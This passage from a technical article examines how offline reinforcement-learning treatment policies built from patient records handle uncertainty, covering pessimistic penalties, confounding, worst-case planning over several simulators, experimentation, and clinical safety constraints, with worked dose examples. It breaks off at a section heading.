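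A Hoeffding margin for a single cell with 20 patients is 0.30. It has to grow to 0.58 to hold simultaneously across all combinations of 750 states and 25 dose pairs.

In the theory, c̃ₖ is the largest total reward possible from decision k onwards. An error at decision k can distort the immediate reward and lead to the wrong later states, and c̃ₖΓₖ covers both effects. Earlier decisions therefore have a larger weight. If each of three decisions can earn up to 1, the weights are 3, 2 and 1.

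#### Two ways to calculate the uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues give two versions of Γ. In the linear version, the next state equals Wₖφₖ(hₖ, aₖ) plus random noise, where φₖ is a list of features of the history and treatment and Wₖ is a table of weights to learn. The uncertainty is

Γₖ = min{ 2, 2C √(φₖᵀ Λₖ⁻¹ φₖ) }.

The matrix Λₖ is the sum of φₖφₖᵀ over the recorded patients, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The constant C depends on the noise and the number of measurements. The cap is 2 because the absolute differences between two probability distributions can't add up to more than that.

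The square root measures how unfamiliar a case is. If each feature marks one cell, the square root is about 1/√n, where n is the number of patients in the cell. That is 0.05 for the usual dose and 0.5 for the rare one, the same tenfold difference as in the Hoeffding margins. With general features, patients in similar cells also reduce the uncertainty.

The other version uses a *Gaussian process*, a flexible model that treats the unknown response as a random smooth curve and predicts mainly from similar cases. Its uncertainty is

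Γ(x) = (βₙ/σ) √ĥ(x, x),

where x is the history and treatment, σ is the size of the noise, and ĥ(x, x) is the variance that remains after the model has seen the records. This variance is small near recorded cases and grows with distance from them. The factor βₙ makes the bound hold for all cases together. A Gaussian process can follow a drug effect that levels off at high doses, but it needs more data than a linear model.

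#### The search for a policy

POLAR uses an *actor-critic* method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how good its choices are. At the start, the policy gives every treatment the same probability. The critic then uses the simulator to calculate Q(h, a), the expected penalised reward if a patient with history h gets treatment a now and follows the current policy afterwards. The actor updates the probabilities by

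new π(a | h) ∝ old π(a | h) × exp(η Q(h, a)),

where η is the step size, and the two repeat the process.

In the dose example, with η = 1 and the Hoeffding lower estimates as Q, the probability of the usual dose rises from 50% to 58% after one round and to 99.8% after twenty. Without the penalty, the probability of the rare dose rises to 99.8% after twenty rounds instead.

For longer histories, POLAR calculates Q on randomly drawn cases and fits smooth curves to the results, one for every possible sequence of treatments. With 25 dose pairs, there are 15,625 sequences by the third decision and nearly 10 million by the fifth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that long courses of treatment are a challenge.

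#### What the guarantee requires

Zhang and colleagues bound the difference in value between the best policy and the one POLAR returns. Apart from the error left by the search itself, it is at most

Σₖ bₖ E[Γₖ(hₖ, aₖ)],

where the average is over the histories that real patients would have under the best policy. Each bₖ depends on the largest possible rewards and uncertainties from decision k onwards.

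This result is appealing because the records need to cover what the best policy would do, but not every possible treatment. Poor coverage elsewhere still raises the bound through bₖ. With three decisions, rewards between 0 and 1, and some later histories unlike any in the records, the values of bₖ can add up to 20. An average uncertainty of only 0.15 along the best policy's path would then make the bound 3, which is the largest possible loss.

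For the linear version, the shortfall scales roughly as K²/√n, where n is now the number of patients. Zhang and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Keeping the same guarantee therefore requires the number of patients to grow as K⁴. Going from three decisions to our patient's eighteen would require 1,296 times as many patients.

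The Gaussian-process guarantee is weaker, and it requires the true response to be smooth enough and the search to be accurate. More rounds reduce one part of the search's error, but error from the fitted curves also accumulates unless the curves improve too.

These results assume that the chosen type of model can describe how patients really respond. They also assume that Γ is a valid bound, although Γ measures only uncertainty from limited data and so misses confounding.

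### How POLAR performed

Zhang and colleagues first used artificial patients with two measurements, two possible treatments and three decisions. The simulated clinicians chose the better treatment with probability 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55. The researchers varied the number of patients from 50 to 20,000, repeated each setting 100 times, and used a single penalty weight c of 0, 5, 10, 50 or 100.

With 200 patients and clinicians who were right 75% of the time, a penalty weight of c = 50 gave the best policy. Using no penalty gave a worse policy, probably because it overfitted, and c = 100 made the policy too cautious. When clinicians were right 95% of the time, there were few records of the other treatment, and every non-zero penalty did better than no penalty at every sample size. When they were right only 55% of the time, the records covered both treatments well, and weights of 0, 5 or 10 were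 best. In large samples, the choice of weight mattered little.

POLAR outperformed five other methods, including MOPO, particularly with few patients. One of these methods, which learns values without a simulator, matched it at 100,000 patients. The artificial patients followed a linear model, which favours POLAR's linear version. POLAR still performed best when the researchers fitted a Gaussian process instead, but that is an easy test because a Gaussian process can also represent a linear response.

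The sepsis experiment used the first three decisions for 16,265 patients in MIMIC-III. Each state had 43 measurements, each treatment was one of 25 dose pairs, and the reward was the negative of the SOFA score. There was about one patient for each possible sequence of three treatments, so the method depends heavily on the Gaussian process to combine evidence from similar cases. The experiment split the patients in half 200 times, each time training on one half and estimating the policy's value on the other by reweighting the records.

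Policies with c = 5, 10 or 20 had higher estimated values than the policy with no penalty. The best was c = 20, while c = 50 did worse. POLAR also scored higher than four other algorithms, but the comparison did not include the clinicians' policy, so it doesn't show an improvement on usual care. Three decisions are too few to capture fluid-related harm that appears days later. SOFA is also a doubtful goal because part of it records vasopressor treatment, and the penalty may have made the policy pursue that goal more reliably.

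POLAR's doses looked more plausible than those of its competitors. Like clinicians, POLAR moved towards more vasopressor at later decisions, whereas MOPO recommended almost the same mix of doses each time. Another method recommended vasopressor doses at the first decision that Zhang and colleagues considered dangerously large. POLAR's resemblance to clinicians is reassuring, but a method could achieve it by imitation alone. One competitor built for imitation came closer to the clinicians' doses than POLAR did, but its estimated value was lower.

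### Pessimism without a simulator

A team can also penalise estimated values directly, without simulating patients. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian statistics to find a set of plausible value models that, given the records, has a total probability of 90% or 95%. It scores each treatment by the lowest value that any model in the set gives it, then chooses the treatment with the highest score. In the dose example, if all survival rates are equally likely beforehand, a 95% interval starts at about 0.65 for the usual dose and 0.48 for the rare one. The method therefore chooses the usual dose again, but the gap between the doses is smaller than with the cruder Hoeffding margin.

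In Zhou and colleagues' method, the user sets a probability instead of a penalty weight. In a small artificial problem with two treatments, they found that their method performed much more consistently than an earlier pessimistic method, which was highly sensitive to its weight. A probability is easier to interpret than a weight of 20, but it is meaningful only if the statistical model is adequate.

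Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, measures how unfamiliar each recorded state and treatment is by its average distance from the ten nearest others. The most typical 30% of records incur no penalty, and the rest lose more reward the more isolated they are. This takes little computation because the program can calculate every penalty before training. However, the method relies on similar patients responding similarly, which can fail when a small change in dose crosses a dangerous threshold.

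On sepsis records from MIMIC-III, the penalty reduced agreement with clinicians from 68.7% to 64.2% overall, but raised it from 75.0% to 86.4% in the last few steps of each stay. The average deviation from clinicians' vasopressor doses rose from 0.496 to 0.572. Wanjari takes a small rise in estimated value over the clinicians' choices as evidence that the policy improves on them, but that estimate came from the policy's own value network. Neither the agreement figures nor the value estimate shows whether patients would live longer. Agreement near the end of a stay is especially hard to interpret because it includes the last treatments of patients who died.

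### Choosing the weight without trying it on patients

All of these methods except Zhou and colleagues' require users to choose a penalty weight or threshold. Users cannot base this choice on the unpenalised score in the simulator, because that score is, in principle, highest when the penalty is zero. Zhang and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which Jiang and colleagues suggest for choosing the planning horizon. Cross-validation is sensible, but weak penalties produce the policies that differ most from clinicians' choices, and value estimates from held-out records are least reliable for those policies.

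One could also check whether the penalty covers the simulator's errors by splitting the records in half, as in the earlier test for lucky cells, and then doing the following.

1. Fit the simulator on one half and group its predictions by how many patients support them.
2. In each group, look at the treatments that the unpenalised optimiser would choose, and compare their predicted survival with actual survival in the other half.
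3. Find the smallest weight that would have lowered the predictions to the actual results, and use the largest such weight across the groups.
4. Remove every patient who received some uncommon dose, refit the simulator, and check that the penalty also covers its errors on those patients.

In the earlier test, the simulator predicted 100% survival for the rare doses that the optimiser chose, based on only two patients per cell. Survival in the other half of the records was about 50%. The Hoeffding margin for two patients is 0.96, and subtracting a little over half of it from the prediction would close the gap. The fourth step is a harder test because the simulator has to predict outcomes for a treatment absent from its training data, as it must when an optimiser tries new doses.

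If several penalty weights pass but lead to different doses for our patient, the largest is the natural default. The team should still show doctors how the treatment changes with the weight, because the heavier penalty may also have ruled out a useful treatment.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

MOReL uses disagreement between networks to detect predictions the data do not support, but networks trained on the same patients can make the same mistake. Suppose a team trains five networks, each on a random resample of the 404 patients in the dose example. All four patients who received the rare dose survived, and each resample has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. The chance that all five resamples do so is about nine in ten. If the networks then fit their data, they will all predict 100% survival at the rare dose, and their disagreement will be close to zero.

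MOPO's measure could do even worse here. It uses the spread of outcomes that the networks predict, and outcomes vary on the usual dose, where 70% of patients live and 30% die. The standard deviation of survival is 0.46 for the usual dose and zero for the rare one. With λ = 1, networks that matched the records exactly would give the usual dose a penalised value of 0.24 and the rare dose 1.00. The penalty would favour the rare dose because all four patients who received it happened to survive. Real networks also learn from neighbouring cells, which should soften the effect, but a well-documented drug with variable results can still incur a larger penalty than a rarely used one.

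In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), who included developers of both MOPO and MOReL, found that uncertainty estimates from neural networks were inaccurate and led to poor performance in certain scenarios. COMBO does not estimate uncertainty explicitly. It learns values from both real records and simulated runs, and lowers the values of simulated states and actions that the records do not support. The policy still depends on how support is defined.

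Other experiments are more favourable to ensembles. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties with the simulator's true error on a hopping robot, and the variance across an ensemble tracked that error most closely. Longer simulated runs also usually improved performance when combined with larger penalties, so a trustworthy penalty could reduce the need to keep runs short. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) reports well-calibrated uncertainty from 20 networks selected from 30, but says some correlation between them may be inevitable.

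However, the 2021 comparison also found that successful penalties can assign high certainty to cases far from the records. This is appropriate if the network extrapolates correctly. Robotics researchers can check by running the true environment, but a hospital can't. Counting similar patients is cruder than measuring disagreement within an ensemble, but it would at least flag the rare dose in this example. It seems prudent to require both enough similar patients and agreement between networks before treating a prediction as known.

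Most penalties also depend on only one state and treatment at a time. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that this overlooks how uncertainty about the simulator as a whole affects long-term reward. For example, we may not know whether our patient's type of heart failure makes fluid dangerous. If it does, all eighteen simulated steps are wrong in the same direction. The paper's method includes uncertainty about the whole simulator when it estimates a policy's value.

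### The pull back towards usual care

Pessimism helps avoid treatments that only appear better, but it also rejects some that are better. Suppose the rare dose truly saves 75% of patients and the usual dose 70%, and the records match those rates. If the records include 400 patients on the usual dose, they would need about 133 on the rare dose before its lower estimate exceeded that of the usual dose.

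If clinicians chose the rare dose for only 1% of patients, the usual dose would have 99 times as many patients, and its margin would shrink close to zero long before the rare dose's did. For the optimiser to choose the rare dose, that dose's margin would have to fall to about 0.055. That takes about 600 patients on the rare dose, or 60,000 patients in that one state. MedDreamer's sepsis data, spread over 750 states, would provide about 500 decisions in each. An improvement of five percentage points would be well worth having, but a pessimistic optimiser with this margin would almost never choose the rare dose.

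Penalties work worst for unusual patients, because there is little data on any of their treatment options. Suppose six of twelve similar patients survived on one dose and both of two survived on another. The lower estimates of survival are 0.11 and 0.04, so the optimiser picks the first dose, mostly because more people had it. In such a case the system should make no recommendation and tell the doctors how little evidence there is.

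If doctors follow the policy and always give the usual dose, the next version of the simulator will have no more evidence about the rare dose, and the penalty will remain. A hospital that suspects the rare dose is better would have to give it to more patients in a trial.

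## Guarding against errors that more records would not remove

A pessimistic penalty accounts for the error that comes from having few patients, but not for the error that comes from how doctors chose who received each dose. In a variant of the dose example, the usual dose still has 280 survivors among 400 patients and a lower estimate of 0.632, but doctors gave the rare dose to 40 patients who were already recovering, and all of them survived. The margin for 40 patients is 0.215, so the rare dose's lower estimate is 0.785, and the penalised optimiser gives the rare dose to everyone in that state.

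More records of the same kind would make this worse. If doctors kept their habit until 400 recovering patients had taken the rare dose, the margin would shrink to 0.068 and the lower estimate would rise to 0.932.

Suppose that 200 of the 440 patients were already recovering and would have survived on either dose. Doctors gave 40 of them the rare dose and 160 the usual one. The other 240 all got the usual dose, and half of them died. These numbers match the records exactly. If all 440 had taken the usual dose, 320 (73%) would have lived. If all had taken the rare dose, the survivors would have been the 200 recovering patients plus an unknown share q of the other 240. If q is 30%, 272 patients would have lived, 48 fewer than on the usual dose.

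*Sampling error* comes from having few patients and shrinks as records accumulate. *Structural error* comes from how the records came about or how the model uses them, and more records do not remove it. One source is confounding by indication. Another is mismeasurement. If the chart holds the dose a doctor ordered but the pump regularly delivers less, every new record repeats the mistake. A third source is a wrong model form, as with the formula that left out the wind.

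As with other confounding, neither comparing networks nor splitting the records would expose this error. If the team recorded whether each patient was already recovering, they could see the problem, because the simulator would then have no examples of the rare dose among the other 240 patients. A penalty would rule out the dose for those patients, but q would still be unknown.

### Planning for the worst of several simulators

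Since the records fit any value of q, a team can keep several simulators, one for each plausible value, and look for a policy that does acceptably in all of them. The usual formulation is the *max-min* objective,

max over π of min over m ∈ M of J(π, m),

where M is the set of plausible models and J(π, m) is the value of policy π if model m is true. Each policy gets the score it would earn under the model that is worst for it, and the optimiser picks the policy with the best such score.

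For a single decision, the Hoeffding penalty's lower estimate is the worst survival rate in a set, but that set contains only rates within the sampling margin of the observed one. To guard against confounding, the set must also include the rates predicted by models that fit the records equally well but make different predictions about untried treatments.

In the example, if q could be anything from 0 to 1, the rare dose's worst case is 45% survival, and the optimiser keeps the usual dose. It would switch only if q were above 50%, the survival rate of the same patients on the usual dose, in every model in the set. The choice of treatment therefore depends on the lower limit on q, which has to come from outside the records, perhaps from pharmacology or from trials in similar patients. A team that can't agree on a limit can still tell doctors that the break-even value is 50% and ask whether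 they believe q is higher.

A set of models that is too large produces a policy that rarely changes treatment. Suppose that keeping a patient's present dose gives 70% survival under all of ten models, while raising it gives 80% under nine and 60% under the tenth. Max-min keeps the present dose because its worst case is 70% rather than 60%. As the team adds models, each possible change becomes more likely to do harm under at least one of them, until the policy never changes anything. If the set includes a model in which every treatment fails, all policies have the same worst case and the objective cannot rank them.

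### Hidden causes that change during treatment

Confounding is harder to handle over many decisions, because the hidden condition that influences the doctor's choice may depend on earlier treatment. Saghafian (2023), in *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, addresses this with a "cloud" of causal models. The models may all fit the records but differ in how the hidden condition evolves and affects patients. Saghafian doesn't assign probabilities to the models, because the data can't show which is right.

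He scores a policy by

α × (its value under the worst model) + (1 − α) × (its value under the best model),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the *pessimism level*. Max-min is the case α = 1, which he considers over-cautious in most applications. In the ten-model example, raising the dose scores 80 − 20α, so the optimiser raises it if α is below 0.5. The score uses only the two extremes, so it would be the same if nine of the ten models had predicted harm.

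His case study concerns kidney-transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic. Doctors give them tacrolimus, which helps prevent organ rejection but can cause diabetes, in which case doctors may add insulin. Each month the policy chooses a low or high dose of tacrolimus, with or without insulin. The patient's true condition is one of nine hidden states, which blood tests reveal only imperfectly. Each state combines one of three levels of tacrolimus in the body with diabetes, prediabetes or neither.

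The method works as follows.

1. Fit a model of how the hidden state changes and how often the tests are wrong, then build a set of models around it. The case study used four.
2. Under each model, keep a running probability for each of the nine states, and update it after every visit.
3. Estimate each candidate policy's long-run quality of life under every model by reweighting the records.
4. Combine the worst and best estimates using α, and choose the policy with the highest result.

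Saghafian reports improvements over the doctors' treatment of 10% to 42%, depending on α, and 10% to 32% for a second version that combines the models earlier in the calculation. At least part of each gain must be estimation error, because no policy could have improved on the doctors' treatment by more than about 9%. The best hidden state scores 0.95 a year, or about 0.079 a month, and the monthly discount factor is 0.95, so a patient who stayed in that state for ever would have a discounted total score of about 1.58. The doctors' treatment scored about 1.46, and the estimates for the learned policies run from 1.61 to 2.09.

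The data also contain fewer recorded measurements than their size suggests. The study has over 63,000 data points on 407 patients, but the hospital recorded follow-up only at months 1, 4 and 12. Saghafian filled in the other nine months by drawing smooth curves through the recorded values. A value for month 5 therefore depends partly on a test from month 12, which no doctor had seen at the time.

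In a separate experiment with artificial patients, he compared the policies with an oracle that had access to the true model. The loss was smallest at α of about 0.25, which supports his case against pure max-min. But it stayed below 0.6% at every α, so the choice of α hardly mattered in that experiment.

#### How much confounding the set covers

The case study builds its four models around a single fit to the records, so all four may share that fit's mistakes. In the dose example, a set of models centred on "the rare dose saves everyone" could easily leave out a model with q = 30%. The main algorithms also assume that the running probabilities capture everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Saghafian argues that this holds for the transplant patients, but the records can't confirm it.

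He also gives a version for cases where it doesn't hold. This version assumes that knowing the hidden state multiplies or divides the probability of any treatment by at most η. With η = 1 there is no confounding. A larger η widens the range of values that a policy might have.

The range grows quickly with the number of decisions, because the factors multiply. Saghafian's experiments used η = 1.02, which allows doctors' hidden knowledge to change each treatment probability by about 2%. Over our patient's eighteen decisions, 1.02¹⁸ is about 1.43, so if estimated survival is 70%, true survival could be anywhere from 49% to almost 100%. No finite η covers the confounded dose example, because patients who weren't recovering had no chance of getting the rare dose.

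### Pausing a prostate-cancer drug

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies max-min training to prostate cancer that has spread and resists standard hormone treatment. The drug abiraterone suppresses testosterone, which some of the cancer cells need. Continuous treatment removes these sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. *Adaptive therapy* pauses the drug so that enough sensitive cells survive to limit the growth of the resistant ones.

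In a pilot trial of a rule called AT50, doctors stopped abiraterone once prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of the amount of tumour, fell below half its starting value, and restarted it when PSA returned to its starting value. The median time to progression was more than double that of a separate cohort treated continuously over the same period. However, only 17 patients followed AT50, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

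#### The simulator and the patients

The simulator uses two equations from earlier work, one for the number of sensitive cells S and one for the number of resistant cells R:

dS/dt = r_S S (1 − (S + R) / (κ(1 − 0.95u))),

dR/dt = r_R R (1 − (cS + R) / κ).

Here u is 1 while the patient takes the drug and 0 during a pause, κ is the largest number of cells the body can support, and r_S and r_R are growth rates. The drug cuts the room available to sensitive cells by 95%. The number c measures how strongly each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones. Its value, 6, was fitted to the PSA records of 32 patients and is the same for all of them.

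Xie and colleagues created new patients by picking one of the 32 and randomly varying the starting numbers of the two kinds of cell. They trained the policy on about a million such patients and tested it on another 1,000. Every 28 days, for up to 65 months, the policy uses the patient's PSA and treatment history to decide whether to give the drug. It must treat at the first visit and whenever PSA is at or above its starting value. The reward is one point for each month before progression, defined as the tumour growing to 120% of its original size.

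They count a patient as *harmed* if progression comes more than three months earlier than it would under continuous treatment, and as *helped* if it comes more than three months later. Three months is the interval between scans in the pilot trial. This comparison is possible only in a simulator, where the same patient can go through both treatments.

| Policy | Average months before progression | Harmed | Helped | Months on the drug |
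|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | – | – | 100% |
| AT50 | 29.6 | 28.4% | 54.0% | 28.7% |
| Learned policy | 50.4 | 0.2% | 91.9% | 30.3% |

AT50 nearly doubles the average but harms more than a quarter of the patients. Those harmed are mostly patients with few resistant cells, probably because their tumours can regrow past the limit between monthly visits while still responding to the drug. The learned policy uses about as much drug as AT50 but gives it in shorter, more frequent courses, with an average of 12.9 courses compared with 6.2.

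The result depends on how the reward defines progression. Xie and colleagues also tried a definition from another study, which counts growth only while the patient is taking the drug. Under that definition, the learned policy scored 53.8 months, the same as a rule that withholds the drug whenever it is allowed to. Growth during a pause did not count as progression, so there was no reason to end a pause early.

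#### Wrong measurements and wrong parameters

The learned policy in the table above was trained and tested in the same simulator, with perfect PSA readings. Xie and colleagues then introduced two kinds of error.

The first error is random variation of up to about 20% in each PSA reading, similar to the normal variation between two tests. More records wouldn't help, because the policy has to act on each new patient's own readings. The error raised the share of patients harmed from 0.2% to 14.4% for the learned policy, and from 28.4% to 43.8% for AT50. A policy trained with such errors harmed only 2.0%.

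The second is a wrong value for c or for the growth rates. The researchers drew 32 alternative pairs, with c ranging from about 2 to 18 and growth from about 22% below to 28% above the fitted rate. They trained the policy against an adversary, a second network that learns to pick the pair that makes the policy do worst. Each month, with probability ρ, the adversary chooses the pair; otherwise the simulator draws one at random, so a higher ρ makes the training more pessimistic. The adversary can change its choice every month, which is harsher than a single wrong value that stays fixed for each patient.

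These are the average months before progression. The last column shows the policy trained with ρ = 0.25.

| Test condition | Continuous | AT50 | Learned policy | Trained with PSA errors | Trained against wrong parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted simulator | 15.8 | 29.6 | 50.4 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| PSA errors | 15.8 | 16.5 | 33.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| Random parameters each month | 16.1 | 19.0 | 45.7 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
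| Adversary chooses in a quarter of months | 15.7 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 46.6 |
| Adversary chooses every month | 12.7 | 11.7 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 23.3 |

Training against wrong parameters lost 1.6 months if the fitted simulator was right and gained about 6 to 8 months if its parameters were wrong. Random parameters help this policy overall because c averages above 6 in the set, which makes the disease easier to control. In these parameter tests, the policies trained against an adversary harmed at most 1.7% of simulated patients, while the ordinary learned policy harmed between 8.6% and 29.1%.

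The protection was weaker in a further test on the 32 fitted patients, which used policies trained on a broader artificial population. When the adversary chose every month, those policies harmed between 8.4% and 16.7% of the patients, compared with 47.3% for the ordinary learned policy. The true worst case may be worse than these figures, because a trained adversary finds only some of the damaging choices.

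Max-min training didn't make this policy overly cautious, but the set of models it used was small, varying only two numbers and keeping the same equations. The simulator also assumes that sensitive and resistant cells produce equal amounts of PSA. If resistant cells produced less, PSA would increasingly underestimate the tumour's size as they took over, and independent monthly errors don't represent that. The set also excludes tumours that develop a new kind of resistance during treatment. The study gives good evidence that a learned policy can be made less sensitive to errors its designers thought of, but its estimate that 92% of patients would be helped depends on how accurate the two equations are.

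### When only an experiment can correct the simulator

A robust policy can perform acceptably when q is unknown, but it doesn't estimate q. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) examines when an operator needs to try actions that look worse in the simulator. The operator runs many similar units at once, such as shops or vending machines, and has a simulator that was exactly right for past data. Then a hidden variable, such as customer demand, begins to drift. The operator can keep the old policy, recalibrate the simulator from the results of that policy, explore other actions everywhere, or run a randomised experiment on some units for a fixed period.

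If nothing has changed, no strategy beats the old policy. Otherwise, the answer depends on whether the drift affects the results the operator already sees. Suppose a hospital treats an infection that has two strains, and doctors can't tell which one a patient has.

- The usual antibiotic saves 80% of patients with strain A and 50% with strain B, while another saves 70% with either. If survival on the usual drug falls to 65%, half the patients must now have strain B. The hospital can work out that the other drug is better without having tried it.
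- The usual antibiotic saves 75% with either strain, while another saves 60% with strain A and 90% with strain B. If strain B rises from 20% to 80% of cases, the other drug's survival rate rises from 66% to 84%. Survival on the usual drug stays at 75%, so the hospital's records show no change.

In the second case, recalibration can't help, however often the hospital does it. Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss can grow with the square of the time remaining after the untried action becomes better, so twice the time can mean about four times the loss. The first case needs no experiment, but the hospital must know how well each drug works against each strain. With three strains, one survival rate would no longer be enough to work out their shares. An experiment can also help when the records reveal an ongoing drift, because a simulator fitted to past data lags behind it.

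Finding an invisible change always involves some expected loss. If nothing has changed and each trial of the other action loses at least p, a test with false-alarm rate a and miss rate b must lose at least p(1 − a − b) on average. Parikh and colleagues therefore set a limit on the loss in each round of experiments and use the simulator to predict how much the experiments will lose. The real loss can exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the simulator's error on the tested actions.

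They tested the strategies on a simulated fleet of vending machines. When stocking mistakes cost little, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, recalibration did best where the drift was hidden. Experiments did best in most scenarios where demand shifted at many machines.

The central point also applies to patients, since records of one treatment can't reveal a change that affects only another unless something known connects the two. Other parts apply less well. The theory assumes that the simulator was exact when the operator calibrated it, but confounding makes a patient simulator wrong from the start. It also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which can be false for infections. The budget is the hardest part to apply, because it would rely on the simulator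 to predict harm from a treatment whose effects it may have wrong, and a gain for later patients doesn't compensate those harmed in the experiment.

The 40 existing records of the rare dose all come from patients who were already recovering, so the experiment would be a randomised trial among patients who are not. Half of these patients survive on the usual dose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, the trial would need nearly 400 patients in each group. If the rare dose lowered survival to 40%, giving it to a full group would cause about 40 extra deaths. Parikh and colleagues don't consider stopping an experiment early, but this trial would need independent monitors with the power to stop it.

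## Setting clinical limits the policy may not trade away

Pessimism and worst-case planning both lower a risky treatment's score, but neither forbids it. Doctors forbid some treatments, such as vasopressor doses above a cap, and want the patient's condition to stay within bounds, such as a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. Fan and colleagues list safety-constrained planning among the requirements for decision support based on simulated patients. A program can enforce a dose limit directly, but it can enforce a limit on the patient's later condition only as well as it can predict that condition.

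### Why a large penalty is not a prohibition

Suppose the reward is 15 for survival and −15 for death, and the team subtracts 10 if the policy exceeds the vasopressor cap. The simulator predicts that a dose above the cap would raise our patient's chance of survival from 40% to 80%. That adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 to the expected reward, which is more than the penalty of 10, so the optimiser exceeds the cap.

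A penalty above 30 would stop this if the breach were certain, because no improvement in survival can be worth more than 30. But if a treatment has a 5% chance of letting her pressure fall below 65, a penalty of 100 lowers the expected reward by only 5, and the optimiser will still choose the treatment if it improves survival by more than about 17 percentage points. To rule out every treatment with a 1% risk, the penalty would have to exceed 3,000. The policy would then give up 10 percentage points of survival to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a brief fall in pressure.

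### A ceiling on expected harm

A *constrained objective* keeps the limit separate from the reward:

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ d.

Here c is a cost, such as 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, and d is the largest expected total cost that doctors will accept. Many algorithms solve this problem through its *Lagrangian*,

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π, r) − λ (J(π, c) − d).

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty weight, which the algorithm raises while expected harm is above d and lowers when expected harm is below d. Doctors therefore choose a rate of harm, d, which is easier to discuss than a weight.

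Suppose the usual dose gives 70% survival and no breaches, while a high dose gives 80% survival and breaches in 10% of patients. If the limit d on breaches is 2%, the best policy gives the high dose to one patient in five, for 72% survival and 2% breaches. With a fixed penalty below 1 per breach (counting each survivor as 1), every patient would get the high dose, and with a penalty above 1, none would. At the solution λ equals 1, which doctors can use to see how changing the limit would affect survival. According to the simulator, raising d from 2% to 3% would save one more patient in a hundred.

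However, the patients in this example are identical, so the policy has to pick at random who gets the high dose, which few doctors would accept. A limit on the average can also let harm concentrate in one group. A 2% limit across all patients allows a 40% breach rate in a group that makes up 5% of them, unless the team sets a separate limit for that group. And if c counts every step spent in breach, one patient in shock for ten steps adds as much to the total as ten patients in shock for one step each.

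### Blocking a dose before the patient gets it

An *action filter*, or shield, checks each dose against a list of permitted ones. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, describes a form that acts after the policy has chosen:

π_safe(s) = π(s) if π(s) is permitted in state s, and a permitted substitute otherwise.

If the rule concerns only the dose, the filter guarantees that the system never recommends a forbidden dose, however wrong the reward or simulator is, but not that the permitted doses are good. A policy capped at one litre of fluid per step can still give our patient eighteen litres in three days, so the team also needs to cap the running total.

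When the team adds the filter also matters. Suppose a policy trained without one withholds fluid at noon and relies on a very high vasopressor dose at four. If the hospital adds the filter only when the policy is used on patients, the filter blocks that dose and the patient gets neither treatment. Training with the filter in place lets the optimiser account for the dose limit when choosing earlier treatments.

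A team can also build the permitted list from clinicians' past choices. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, use a method called batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only treatments with

b(a | s) ≥ τ,

where b(a | s) is the estimated probability that clinicians would choose treatment a in state s. The 3% rule that Futoma and Sharma used with their colleagues is a version of this. Such a rule excludes rare doses, but it permits any harmful dose that clinicians gave often.

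The restriction applies to each dose separately. Suppose clinicians give the largest fluid dose to 10% of patients in every state our patient passes through. A policy would then be allowed to choose that dose at all eighteen decisions. If clinicians chose independently at each step, the chance of a recorded patient getting that course would be 10⁻¹⁸. Although clinicians sometimes give each of these doses, the full course would soon put the patient in a condition that the records don't cover.

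### Guarding both the dose and the patient's state

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this drift by adding two kinds of constraint when maximising the reward in a learned simulator.

The first is a *guardian*, a boundary around the combinations of state and treatment in the records. In the theory, the boundary encloses the smallest region of a certain polynomial shape that leaves out no more than a chosen share of the records. In the experiments, Yan and colleagues estimated how densely the records cluster around each combination and drew the boundary at a density that left a chosen share outside. Each simulated step outside the boundary counts as 1, and the expected discounted total must stay below a limit, so a policy can still cross the boundary occasionally.

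The second constraint is a safety cost based on clinical limits. Oxygen saturation should be at least 92%, and urine output at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, which is 140 mL per four-hour step for a 70 kg patient. The guardian and the safety cost address different risks, because a combination can be common in the records and still be dangerous, or look harmless in the simulator only because the records contain nothing like it.

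#### What the theory promises

The central theorem concerns a policy trained with slightly stricter limits than the real ones. With high probability, such a policy also meets the real limits on real patients, and its reward is close to the best available under the constraints. The stricter limits have to absorb the difference between simulated and true cost, which has two parts. One comes from errors in the simulator and shrinks as records accumulate. The other covers what happens if the patient leaves the recorded region after H steps:

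ε_H = γ^(H+1) (2 − γ) c_max / (1 − γ)²,

where c_max is the largest cost of one step.

For stays as short as our patient's, this allowance is too large to be useful. With H = 18, γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1, ε_H is about 8,300, although the discounted total cost can never exceed 100. With γ = 0.9, it is 14.9 against a maximum of 10. No team could tighten a limit by that much. The theorem assumes endless stays, so a version for stays that end at step 18 could drop this term. But at γ = 0.99, the other part would still multiply the simulator's error by about 1,700. The theorem shows that more data and better containment make the limits more reliable, but it can't be used to certify a sepsis policy and doesn't account for confounding.

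#### What the experiments found

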